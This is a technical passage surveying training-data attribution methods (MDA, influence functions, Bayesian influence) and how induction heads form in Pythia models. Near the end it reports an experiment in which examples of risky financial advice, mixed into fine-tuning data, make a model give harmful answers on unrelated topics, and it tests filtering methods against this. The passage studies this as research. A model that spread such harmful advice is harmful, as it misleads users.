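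The value and output matrices cannot share a block because their inputs differ. $W_V$ takes the residual vector at each position as input, while $W_O$ takes an attention-weighted mixture of values from many positions. Chen and colleagues therefore give each matrix its own block. A text's influence on an induction head is then the sum of three influences, computed separately for the query-key block, $W_V$ and $W_O$.

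For a previous-token head, whose score depends only on attention, the query-key term is the whole influence.

Adding the blocks' influences can count the same effect twice. For example, if a head has a single value weight $v$ and a single output weight $o$, its output is proportional to $ov$, so changing either weight rescales the output. An exact calculation with the Gauss-Newton matrix counts this effect once, but adding separate influences for $v$ and $o$ doubles every score, which leaves the ranking the same. With full matrices, the overlap varies between directions, so the ranking can change.

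Chen and colleagues argue that the remaining interactions are negligible because the query-key block already contains the strongest one. But the training signal for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ depends on whether the head can already copy, and therefore on the current state of $W_V$ and $W_O$. The full Hessian contains this dependence as second derivatives between the blocks, which the sum omits.

### MDA's procedure and its cost

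With the unit, its score and a checkpoint chosen, MDA proceeds in this order:

1. Estimate the EK-FAC curvature of the unit's weights on a subset of the training data.
2. Compute the gradient of $f_{\text{probe}}$ with respect to those weights, using synthetic test sequences.
3. Multiply this gradient by the inverse curvature to obtain a single vector, $v = \hat H^{-1}\nabla f_{\text{probe}}$.
4. For each training text, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's weights, take its dot product with $v$, and reverse the sign.
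5. Sort the texts by the result and select those with the highest scores.

This order saves a great deal of computation because the computationally intensive step, multiplying by the inverse curvature, happens only once for the unit. Each training text then requires only a gradient and a dot product. With a million texts, the other order would require a million multiplications by the inverse curvature.

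The gradients still require a pass through every text. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing them for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself, so they searched only part of the corpus. In some experiments, they first selected 10,000 texts that shared words with the query. For MDA, Chen and colleagues don't filter texts this way, but they search only the stretch of training in which the unit forms. For the induction head in Pythia-14M, they still had to search 1,024,000 training sequences.

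They report the following running times on Nvidia A100 GPUs.

| Model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 11.6 |
| Pythia-31M | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 47.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 384 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters grows about 500-fold and the computation required grows about 33-fold. The comparison is rough because the number of texts in the Pythia experiments varied with model size. Restricting the calculation to one head reduces this computation, but each text must still pass through the model, and the gradient must travel back from the output to the layer that contains the head.

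The restriction also makes the gradients small enough to store. For one head in Pythia-14M, the gradients of all 1,024,000 sequences would take about 67 gigabytes at standard precision. A researcher who saved them could try other scores or damping values at the same checkpoint without processing the texts again. Grosse and colleagues found that for whole language models, loading gradients from disk was slower than recomputing them.

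### Why repetitive text scores highly

The top-ranked texts for induction heads are full of repetition, such as the XML fragment that repeats "YnBsaX". The form of the gradient helps explain this. By the earlier formula for $W_Q$, raising a head's attention from position $t$ to the correct earlier position changes $W_Q$ along an outer product $a_t h_t^{\top}$, where $h_t$ is the current residual vector and $a_t$ points towards the desired key.

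A training text changes $W_Q$ along a sum of similar products, $\sum_{t'} b_{t'} h_{t'}^{\top}$. Here $b_{t'}$ is the change in the query at position $t'$ that would most reduce the loss on that text. Leaving out constant factors and the curvature, the influence through $W_Q$ is

$$\sum_{t,\,t'} (a_t \cdot b_{t'})\,(h_t \cdot h_{t'}),$$

where $t$ runs over positions in the test sequences and $t'$ over positions in the training text. Under K-FAC the two dot products become $a_t^{\top}\Sigma_g^{-1}b_{t'}$ and $h_t^{\top}\Sigma_x^{-1}h_{t'}$, so the sum keeps its form.

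A term is large only if both of its factors are. Suppose the current token in a test sequence is "lamp". The factor $h_t \cdot h_{t'}$ is large when the current token in the training text is also "lamp", or has a similar vector. The factor $a_t \cdot b_{t'}$ is large when attending to a key that encodes "the previous token was lamp" would help the model predict the training text. Both conditions hold when "lamp" appears again in the training text and is about to be followed by the same token as before. Because the test sequences contain many random tokens, the sum is larger for training text with this kind of repetition, whichever tokens are repeated.

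In repetitive text, the relationship holds at many positions, so the terms add up. In ordinary prose, more attention to some other earlier token often lowers the loss, and the terms are small or cancel out. The size of $b_{t'}$ also depends on how badly the model predicts the next token. A meaningless string has a high loss on its second appearance unless the model can copy it from the first, whereas a common phrase is easy to predict without copying. This may be why strings that look like noise rank above repetitive natural sentences.

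Chen and colleagues claim only that such alignment is "often" associated with repetition. Their test sequences are repetitive, so a ranking dominated by repetitive text is partly a consequence of the score. Testing whether these texts speed up the head's formation would require retraining.

### The assumptions and their defence

The derivation assumes the model is at a minimum of the training loss, but MDA computes influence while the unit is still forming, when the model is far from any minimum and the loss gradient on the unit's weights is not zero. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) makes this objection to gradient-based attribution in general, and adds that a deep network's loss is not locally convex either.

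The curvature matrix may also have no exact inverse. For example, doubling an attention head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves the head's output unchanged, apart from any bias terms, so the Gauss-Newton curvature along this path is exactly zero. Damping the matrix and splitting it into blocks both make it invertible, but they also change it. The Gauss-Newton matrix is least reliable early in training, because the part of the Hessian it drops shrinks only as the model's predictions approach their targets.

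Defenders of influence functions reply that the damped formula is the right answer to a different question. Grosse and colleagues adopt this argument from earlier work by Bae and colleagues (2022). Starting from the current weights $\theta_s$, whether or not training has converged, they consider the problem

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta_s) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_s\rVert^2,$$

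where $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ has moved from its current output. The solution lowers the loss on $z$ while keeping the other outputs and the weights close to where they are. Its rate of change with $\epsilon$ is exactly $-(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This requires no minimum of the training loss. In tests on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC's estimates correlated with solutions of this problem better than raw gradient products did. They did about as well as a much slower iterative method.

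Influence functions may not measure what matters for a unit's origin, and Grosse and colleagues themselves expected the method to miss the formation of complex circuits. It estimates the effect of a small adjustment that leaves the model's other outputs nearly unchanged, whereas a forming induction head changes many outputs at once. It also ignores later training steps, which could amplify or erase the adjustment. Sindlinger and colleagues observe that the usual fixes make influence functions diverge from the effect of removing an example and retraining. But they add that this effect is also an unreliable standard, because it varies randomly between training runs and can miss what examples do as a group.

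Another defence of influence functions comes from unrolled differentiation, which tracks an example's effect through every step of training. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that the result of unrolling converges to the influence formula even when the loss has no unique minimum, provided that training converges to a set of minima and the example does not push the weights along the flat directions within that set. The proof therefore supports using influence functions at the end of training much more than halfway through.

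Unrolled differentiation could also replace the formula. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that it does not depend on convergence and can account for the order of the training batches. Sindlinger and colleagues left such methods out of their evaluation because they scale poorly to many queries. This matters less for unit-level attribution, where a study may need only one score for one head. Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling weights near a checkpoint.

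None of these defences covers MDA's decision to ignore the rest of the model. A text can influence a unit without having any gradient on its weights. Suppose that the second of two weights is the unit, that its score is simply the value of that weight, and that the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Text A, with gradient (−2, 0), directly changes only the first weight, so MDA would give it an influence of zero. But when the first weight changes, the best value of the second changes too, so the full formula gives A an influence of −2/3.

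In a transformer, the first weight could belong to a previous-token head and the second to the induction head that depends on it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge such indirect effects and considered adding up influence along the whole path, but decided against it because the total would mix a text's direct effect on the previous-token head with its effect on that head through the induction head.

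## Choosing the point in training at which to measure

Every factor in the influence formula depends on the model's weights, so the choice of checkpoint partly determines which texts rank highest.

### Why the final checkpoint can mislead

Suppose a previous-token head gives the preceding token an attention weight of $A$. As that token's pre-softmax score rises, $A$ rises at a rate of $A(1-A)$. This rate is 0.25 when $A$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $A$ is 0.99. At the end of training, the attention weight of a nearly perfect head therefore has almost no gradient, which shrinks the measured influence of every text.

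The influences usually shrink by different factors, which can change their ranking, because a head rarely becomes perfect at every position at once. The positions where it still attends to the wrong token keep a larger gradient and dominate the calculation. MDA would then give higher ranks to texts that correct the head's remaining errors, and these may differ from the texts that formed it.

Similar shifts occur when researchers measure influence on a whole model. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scores a training example by how much its update reduces the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones. In Pythia models, literary texts scored relatively well early in training, and scientific and technical texts scored relatively well later. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average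 score peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) uses a different measure, which accounts for the order of the data, and finds that examples from the early and late stages of training affect the final model most. Both measures use the final model as their reference point, but the strongest induction head in Pythia-14M forms within the first 1.5% of training.

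### Setting a formation window

A formation window is the stretch of training in which a unit's score rises from noise to its mature level. For an induction head, Chen and colleagues start the window when the prefix-matching score rises above its noise floor of about 0.1 and end it when the score settles at 0.4 to 0.5. In Pythia-14M, most of the rise happens between steps 1,200 and 2,000. The score then fluctuates slightly, which they attribute to a tradeoff between induction and other things the model is learning.

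Pythia's public checkpoints are too sparse to follow this rise. They come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, so there are none between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Chen and colleagues therefore retrained the four smallest Pythia models from scratch with the original settings and saved checkpoints much more often during the formation windows.

To measure how much accuracy their method loses between public checkpoints, Nishida and colleagues compared exact scores for Pythia-70M with an approximation that treats every example between two checkpoints as if the model had processed it at the first one. The correlation was 0.95 between steps 100,000 and 101,000, 0.81 between 10,000 and 11,000, and 0.62 between 1,000 and 2,000. The approximation was weakest early in training, when induction heads form.

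Chen and colleagues searched the following training steps for influential texts.

| Model | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0–1,199 | 1,000–1,999 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,099 | 0–1,199 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–899 | 0–999 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–699 | 0–799 |

In every model, the window for the previous-token head ends first, as expected if the induction head depends on it. All but one of these windows start at step 0, so they include texts the model processed before the score began to rise. The window for the induction head in Pythia-14M starts at step 1,000 and leaves out the first 1,024,000 sequences, so the ranking cannot include texts that helped prepare the head during those steps.

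### Influence as a covariance

A formation window narrows the search, but it does not solve the problem that the classical formula assumes a minimum of the loss. Lee, Smith, Adam and Hoogland, in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use the Bayesian influence function instead, because it is well defined at any checkpoint. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, developed the version for single checkpoints. It replaces the single set of weights $w^*$ with a probability distribution over nearby weights:

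$$p_\beta(w) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_i \beta_i\,\ell_i(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on training example $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the weight given to that example, normally 1. The distribution favours weights with a low training loss, and the last term keeps them close to the checkpoint. The influence of example $i$ on a quantity $\phi$ is the rate at which the average of $\phi$ changes as $\beta_i$ increases. Differentiating the average gives

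$$\text{BIF}(i, \phi) = \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\ell_i] + \mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i] = -\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi).$$

For example, let $\phi$ be the score of an induction head. If the score tends to be higher at nearby weights where the loss on a text is lower, the covariance is negative and the text has a positive influence on the head. When $\phi$ is itself a loss, a text with negative influence is helpful, as in the classical case.

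The result is closely related to the classical formula. If the loss is roughly quadratic around a minimum, the distribution is a Gaussian with covariance $(H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. If $\phi$ and $\ell_i$ are also roughly linear over this region, the negative covariance is

$$-\nabla\phi^{\top}(H + \gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i,$$

which is the damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping. Away from such a simple case, the covariance also reflects higher-order effects that the classical formula drops.

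To estimate the covariance, a program starts at the checkpoint and takes many small, noisy training steps:

$$w_{s+1} = w_s - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k \in B_s}\nabla\ell_k(w_s) + \gamma(w_s - w^*)\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon).$$

In this update, $B_s$ is a random batch of $m$ of the $n$ training examples, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $\beta$ is now a single number that sets how strongly the training loss constrains the samples. The last term is random noise with variance $\epsilon$. At each step, the program records the losses on the examples of interest and the value of $\phi$, and calculates their covariance at the end. Lee and colleagues use a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

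The Bayesian method needs no model of the curvature and works for any differentiable network, but each recorded step requires a forward pass over every example of interest. For Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues ran four chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint on 600 short sequences. Doing the same for the 1,024,000 sequences in MDA's search would take about 800 million forward passes per checkpoint, whereas MDA needs one gradient per sequence. The Bayesian method is therefore better suited to following a few texts across many checkpoints than to searching a large corpus.

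Sampling also introduces error. Kreer and colleagues warn that the usual convergence guarantees may not hold for neural networks, and that there is no rigorous way to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$. These settings also define what the method measures, since a larger $\gamma$ confines the samples to a smaller region around the checkpoint.

At an early checkpoint, the model has not yet processed most of its training data. Lee and colleagues therefore set $\beta_i$ to 0 for each example the model has not processed. The example's influence then measures the effect of introducing it rather than giving it more weight.

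### Why influence can change sign

Singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models such as neural networks, predicts that learning can jump between distinct kinds of solution, called phases. The posterior distribution favours the phase with the lowest value of $nL + \lambda \log n$, where $L$ is the phase's loss, $\lambda$ is its complexity and $n$ is the number of training examples.

Suppose a simple phase has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, and a complexity 5 lower. With 1,000 examples, the complex phase has an advantage of 10 from its lower loss but a penalty of about 35 for its extra complexity, so the simple phase is favoured. With 10,000 examples, the advantage grows to 100 and the penalty only to about 46, so the complex phase is favoured. The switch happens at around 4,200 examples. Lee and colleagues use this growth in data as an idealised picture of training, although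 they acknowledge that the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training is the main gap in their theory.

Near such a switch, some of the sampled weights belong to the old phase $U$ and some to the new phase $V$. If $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ are their shares, the covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j) = \underbrace{\pi_U C_U + \pi_V C_V}_{\text{within phases}} + \underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between phases}}.$$

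$C_U$ and $C_V$ are the covariances inside each phase, and $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in phase $U$.

For example, suppose the average loss on one example falls from 2.0 in the old phase to 1.0 in the new one, and the average loss on another falls from 1.5 to 1.0. Within each phase, the covariance of the two losses is −0.06. With half the samples in each phase, the between-phase part is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1.0 \times 0.5 = 0.125$, and the total is +0.065. With 90% of the samples in one phase, the between-phase part is only 0.045, and the total is −0.015.

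Because influence is the negative of the covariance, each example helps the model learn the other during the transition but hinders it before and after. With these numbers, the sign changes when the smaller phase holds about 14% of the samples. A researcher who measured influence only at the end of training would conclude that the first example made the second harder to learn, although it helped during the transition.

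The between-phase part is largest when the phases have equal shares, so influence can peak at a transition. It is also largest for examples whose losses differ most between the phases. If the new phase contains an induction head, those examples would include texts with repeated random strings. But influence may not peak at the transition, because the covariances within the two phases may differ. A sampler held close to one checkpoint might also never reach the other phase, in which case it would miss the between-phase part.

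### A toy hierarchy

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions in a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units. The network learns which of 15 properties belong to each of eight objects, such as a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. With small initial weights, such a network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

The order follows from the statistics of the data. Each distinction corresponds to a mode, a pattern in the correlations between objects and properties, with strength $s$. The network's own strength on that mode grows along an S-shaped curve and reaches half of $s$ at time

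$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{g_0} - 1\right),$$

where $g_0$ is its initial strength and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The network therefore learns broad distinctions, which have stronger modes, before finer ones.

The influence of "dog" on "sparrow" changes sign during this process. While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, "dog" helps it learn "sparrow" because both are animals. Once it starts separating mammals from birds, "dog" hinders the learning of "sparrow". The influence peaks when the network's internal representations of the two groups begin to diverge.

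To check this, the researchers removed each object in turn, retrained the network and compared the losses throughout training. The changes in loss had a similar shape to the Bayesian estimates. For the main comparison, they had chosen the sampler settings that correlated best with this retraining test, so the agreement is partly due to tuning. But the sign changes also appear with other methods. A mathematical derivation that uses no sampler gave the same pattern, and damped classical influence functions showed a similar trend when computed at successive points in training.

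In a second test, they removed "dog" for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning of "cat" most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped most. Both times matched extremes in the estimated influence. For "sparrow", the most sensitive period came earlier. The researchers measured the change in loss only during each removal, so this test does not show how long the effect lasted.

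These sign changes also create a problem for methods that sum an example's influence over all of training. "Dog" helps early on and harms later, so the two effects could cancel out and leave a total near zero, even though "dog" mattered at both stages.

### Tokens in language models

For Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues measured influence between individual tokens and averaged it over classes of token. They used correlations instead of raw covariances so that tokens with highly variable losses would not dominate. One class, induction patterns, contains tokens that complete a pair of adjacent tokens that appeared earlier in the text. Influence between tokens in this class strengthened for roughly 30,000 steps, starting at about step 128, and then declined.

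This starts long before step 1,200, when the strongest induction head in Chen and colleagues' version of the model begins to rise steeply. One possible reason is that the class includes common word pairs such as "New York", which a model can predict without copying.

For other token classes, the influence changed sign. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but soon began to hinder each other as the model learned to tell them apart. When Lee and colleagues separated the brackets by type, the opening and closing forms of curly, square and angle brackets later helped each other, but those of parentheses did not.

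A second experiment ruled out the effect of common pairs. The researchers retrained Pythia-14M, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They measured influence between synthetic sequences, each made of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. No two sequences shared any tokens, so learning a token pair from one could not help with another. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply as the induction heads formed, while influence involving the unrepeated halves stayed low.

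The heads' induction scores began to rise just before the influence did, so the rise in influence marks the transition but did not predict it. All these experiments perform output-level attribution, because they use token losses as the target. The Bayesian formula would work equally well with a head's own score as $\phi$. A related measure, the susceptibility, tracks how individual components respond to changes in the data.

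### Upweighting induction patterns at different times

Lee and colleagues then tested directly whether timing matters for the formation of induction heads. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps on text from the Pile, the dataset used for Pythia. In each altered run, they multiplied the loss on induction-pattern tokens by four during one 500-step window. The windows started at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. (The paper refers to five runs but lists these six windows.) All runs had the same initial weights and data order.

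In the unaltered run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000, and their score peaked at about 9,000. The extra weight had very different effects depending on its timing:

- In the earliest windows, it delayed the heads or stopped stable ones from forming.
- From step 2,000 to 2,500, it barely changed when they formed, although their score stayed high for longer after its peak.
- From step 4,000 to 4,500 and from 5,000 to 5,500, the score rose rapidly during the window itself, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

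Influence between induction tokens in the unaltered run followed the same pattern. It was least helpful early on and quickly became more helpful after about step 2,000. Measuring influence in that run thus indicated when extra weight on these tokens would speed up the heads and when it would hold them back.

The experiment has several limits. The researchers compared the altered runs with one that had no extra weight, not with runs that put the same extra weight on other tokens. A fourfold increase in part of the loss could disturb early training whichever tokens it affected. They used only one initialisation and one data order, so it is unclear how much the effects would vary between runs. The last window ended before the heads normally form, so the experiment shows that the model became receptive to these patterns but not whether it later stopped being so.

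### Where the influential examples lie

Chen and colleagues found no change in the training data that coincided with the induction head's abrupt rise. They divided the formation window into intervals of 100 steps, and high-influence examples for the head occurred at about the same rate in each. The influence scores were also distributed similarly across intervals, and positive influence exceeded negative influence by a steady ratio.

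They then replaced the high-influence examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-influence examples from elsewhere in the window (steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400, or 1,900 to 2,000). Examples from each interval promoted the head more than random replacements did, by more than three standard errors. In another run, they masked the gradients of a random 95% of the examples in the window, so those examples had no effect on the weights. The head's score still rose substantially.

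They conclude from these results that an induction head forms through steady accumulation. Ordinary data contain a constant signal that favours the head, and the transition occurs once the model has processed enough tokens. High-influence examples make it occur sooner because they carry more of this signal.

Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Pythia's training data are shuffled, so any type of text should appear at a nearly constant rate. The published algorithm also scores every text with a single set of weights. If Chen and colleagues ran it this way, a text's score does not depend on when the model processed it, so an even distribution of scores can't show whether a text's effect changes during training.

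The masking result shows that the head does not depend on a few irreplaceable examples. But a random 5% of the data contains the same mixture of texts as the full dataset. Pythia's batches have 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so about 51 sequences, or 105,000 tokens, would remain at each step. If most sequences in a batch push the weights in similar directions, removing 95% of them makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction.

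### Whether the two findings conflict

The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Lee and colleagues changed when the model received extra training on induction patterns. Chen and colleagues always intervened at steps 1,400 to 1,500 and changed where in the data the examples came from. Useful examples could be available throughout training even if the model benefits from them only at certain times.

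Lee and colleagues' results conflict with the idea of steady accumulation. In the 3-million-parameter model, early upweighting delayed the head's formation or prevented it. If the head formed once the model had received enough of the right signal, extra signal at the start should have made it form sooner, or at worst had no effect.

Chen and colleagues' experiments do not settle the matter. When they added high-influence examples to Pythia-14M at step 900, before the steep rise, the head formed sooner. But step 900 is more than halfway to the midpoint of the rise, which is around step 1,600. In Lee and colleagues' model, upweighting also worked in the window starting at step 4,000, which was at a similar relative position.

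One experiment could distinguish the two accounts. Researchers could insert the same set of high-influence sequences into Pythia-14M's training at step 200, 600, 1,000, 1,400 or 1,800, in separate runs. Each run would have a control that receives the same number of random sequences at the same step, and researchers would repeat the experiment with several random seeds. If accumulation is right, inserting the sequences at step 200 should speed up the head's formation about as much as inserting them at step 1,000. If receptivity matters, the early insertion should have little effect or delay formation. Researchers could also compute MDA scores for the same sequences at each checkpoint to test whether the method can predict the difference.

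The previous-token head may explain why the model would become receptive. Until that head works, an induction head has nothing to match, so repeated strings may push its weights in unhelpful directions. Researchers could test this by first adding the texts that MDA ranks highest for the previous-token head, so that the head forms earlier. If the head is the bottleneck, induction texts should then also start to help earlier.

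## Testing the scores by changing the training data

An influence score predicts how removing or repeating a text would change the unit. Researchers test this prediction by changing the training data, retraining the model and measuring the unit.

### Removing, repeating, inserting and rewriting

Chen and colleagues remove texts from training by masking their gradients, which keeps every other text at its original training step. If the unit then forms later than it does when the same number of random texts are masked, the chosen texts helped it form in this training run.

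A low score at one checkpoint may only mean that the unit forms later. Suppose an induction head's prefix-matching score normally reaches 0.3 at step 1,600, and masking some texts delays this until step 1,800. The altered run might score 0.15 at step 1,600, but by step 4,000 both runs might score 0.45. The masked texts would then have affected when the head formed but not whether it did, although the scores at step 1,600 alone would suggest that those texts supplied half of the head. To tell delay from prevention, researchers have to keep measuring well past the formation window. Chen and colleagues' altered models eventually reached similar scores, so their results concern timing.

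Repeating the chosen texts tests the prediction in the other direction. If the unit forms sooner with extra copies of these texts than with extra copies of random texts, then more of this material helps, given the rest of the data. But the original copies may still have been redundant. In a corpus with many other repetitive files, an induction head could form on schedule without the chosen ones, and might still form sooner with more of them. The result also depends on when the copies are added. In the upweighting experiment from *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, extra weight on induction patterns sped up the formation of the heads at some steps and delayed it at others.

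Synthetic texts can test an explanation of why certain texts rank highest. If the top texts seem to have only repetition in common, a researcher can generate random strings, repeat them and insert them into training. If the head then forms sooner, repetition alone is enough to speed up its formation, without XML tags or other features of natural files. This is weak evidence about the scores, though, because a researcher could have tried the same strings without computing any influence scores.

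Rewriting changes one property of a text and keeps the rest. In the XML fragment that repeats "YnBsaX", a researcher could replace the second occurrence with a different string of the same length. If this delays the head's formation about as much as masking the whole fragment, the repeated string was probably what mattered. But the rewritten fragment could also train the model against copying, because the same tag now appears twice with different strings after it, and a head that copies the first string makes the model's prediction worse. Part of any delay could come from this effect rather than from the loss of the repetition.

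These tests measure the combined effect of a group of texts, so they don't show how much any single text contributes. If masking 100,000 texts lowers a unit's score by 0.1, the average is one millionth per text, but 1,000 of them could produce the whole effect. Researchers could narrow this down by masking the top 1% of texts and the next 9% in separate runs. Even then, the separate effects might not sum to the effect of masking both groups. If two texts teach the model the same thing, masking only one may change nothing, even though masking both delays the unit's formation.

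### The subset-correlation test

Comparing a top-ranked group with a random one checks only one end of the ranking. A method could identify the most helpful 10% of texts and order the rest at random, and it would still pass. Training on many random subsets tests the whole ranking:

1. Draw $K$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ of the training texts, each containing, for example, half of them.
2. Predict the unit score for each subset by summing the influences of its texts, $\hat f_k = \sum_{z \in S_k} \mathcal{I}(z)$.
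3. Train a model on each subset and measure its actual unit score $f_k$.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted score and by actual score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The sum in step 2 is not itself a unit score, but it should put the subsets in the right order. The usual measure of agreement is the Spearman correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between subset $k$'s two ranks. Suppose five subsets have predicted ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and actual ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences sum to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Of the 120 possible orders of five subsets, 8 give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a useless method would do this well about one time in 15. A convincing test needs many more subsets.

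A high correlation supports both the ranking and the assumption that influences add up. It does not show that the predicted effects are the right size, because multiplying every influence by ten would not change the ranks. Errors on individual texts can also cancel out in the sums.

Nobody appears to have published this test for a unit score. The main papers on unit-level attribution rely on top-ranked groups instead. The test is standard in output-level attribution, where it is called the Linear Datamodeling Score and uses the model's loss on a test example in place of the unit score.

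If most subsets eventually produce an induction head of similar strength, final scores will differ mainly by chance, so researchers applying it to an induction head should measure the head partway through its formation window. Random subsets of a shuffled corpus are also very similar to each other. If the influences of a million texts have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the summed influence of a random half varies by about $500\sigma$, whereas removing the top 100,000 texts would shift the sum by about $175{,}000\sigma$ if the influences followed a bell curve. Noise between training runs could easily hide the differences between random halves.

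One remedy is to sort the texts by influence into 100 blocks of 10,000 and include or exclude whole blocks at random. The sums then vary about 100 times more, but the test applies to blocks rather than single texts. The computation is manageable for a small model. Following the head in Pythia-14M takes about 2,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps, so 70 runs would take about as many steps as training the model once.

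### Recovering influence from subset effects

Dagli and colleagues turn the subset idea into an attribution method, STRIDE. Let $y_k$ be the change in the loss on a test example after removing subset $A_k$ from the training data. If influences add up, then

$$y \approx Mw,$$

where $w$ lists the unknown influences of all the training examples, and $M$ is a table of ones and zeros that records which example belongs to which subset. With far fewer subsets than examples, many different lists $w$ fit the observations. STRIDE assumes that only a few examples matter and looks for a list that is mostly zeros. In theory, the number of subsets required grows in proportion to $k \log(n/k)$, where $k$ is the number of influential examples and $n$ the number of examples in total. For 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, this expression is about 617, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets.

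Dagli and colleagues avoid training 1,000 models by simulating the effect of each subset. For each subset, they fit a small "steering operator", which reads the activations of a frozen model and shifts its output. The operator has to improve predictions on the texts in its subset while leaving predictions on other texts nearly unchanged. A further penalty encourages the simulated effects to be additive. They report higher Linear Datamodeling Scores than competing methods for language-model pretraining, at less than a twelfth of the computing time.

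This form of STRIDE cannot replace retraining for a unit. Its operators change only the model's output, so an attention head keeps the same weights and the same unit score under every operator. The simulated effects are also not evidence that influences are additive, because the fitting procedure rewards additivity.

### Interventions that miss the prediction

Experiments with language models have often found that influence scores are poor predictors of the effect of changing the training data. Bae and colleagues (2022) described the gap between influence functions and retraining, and Li and colleagues (2025) asked in a paper's title whether influence functions work on large language models at all. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites both among the studies that found a weak correspondence between the scores and the actual effects.

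Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026) describes experiments on OLMo-3 7B, an open language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on about 25,000 examples of an assistant's responses. They scored every example for its contribution to each of seven behaviours, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They then removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% and trained again. Their scoring methods included EK-FAC influence functions, a classifier on the model's activations and a second language model that read each example. For most behaviours, none of these methods worked better than removing random examples. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

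Besides a bad ranking, another possible explanation is that no small set of examples is responsible for these behaviours, so no method could find one. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of them. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned the behaviours before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-like data brings them out.

They also ran a test in which the responsible examples were known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, with 6,000 harmless examples. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

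| Method | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Activation classifier | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

With 800 answers per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random removal is small enough to be sampling noise. EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than the method based on activation shifts, yet removing the examples it selected helped less. If influence scores picked out the examples with the greatest effect, removing those examples should have helped more.

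### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Poor results from deletion could mean that influence functions choose the wrong examples, or that deletion is a weak way to change a model. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues, who include all three developers of MDA, distinguished between these possibilities by changing the same examples in different ways. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 instruction-response pairs. The target behaviour was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

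They ranked the pairs by their influence on the probability of abstaining responses to 300 separate questions. They then took the 1,600 pairs at each end of the ranking, 2.5% of the data, and deleted them, doubled their weight in the loss or rewrote their responses. They tested two kinds of rewritten response, one saying that the model could not answer and the other saying that it was willing to comply.

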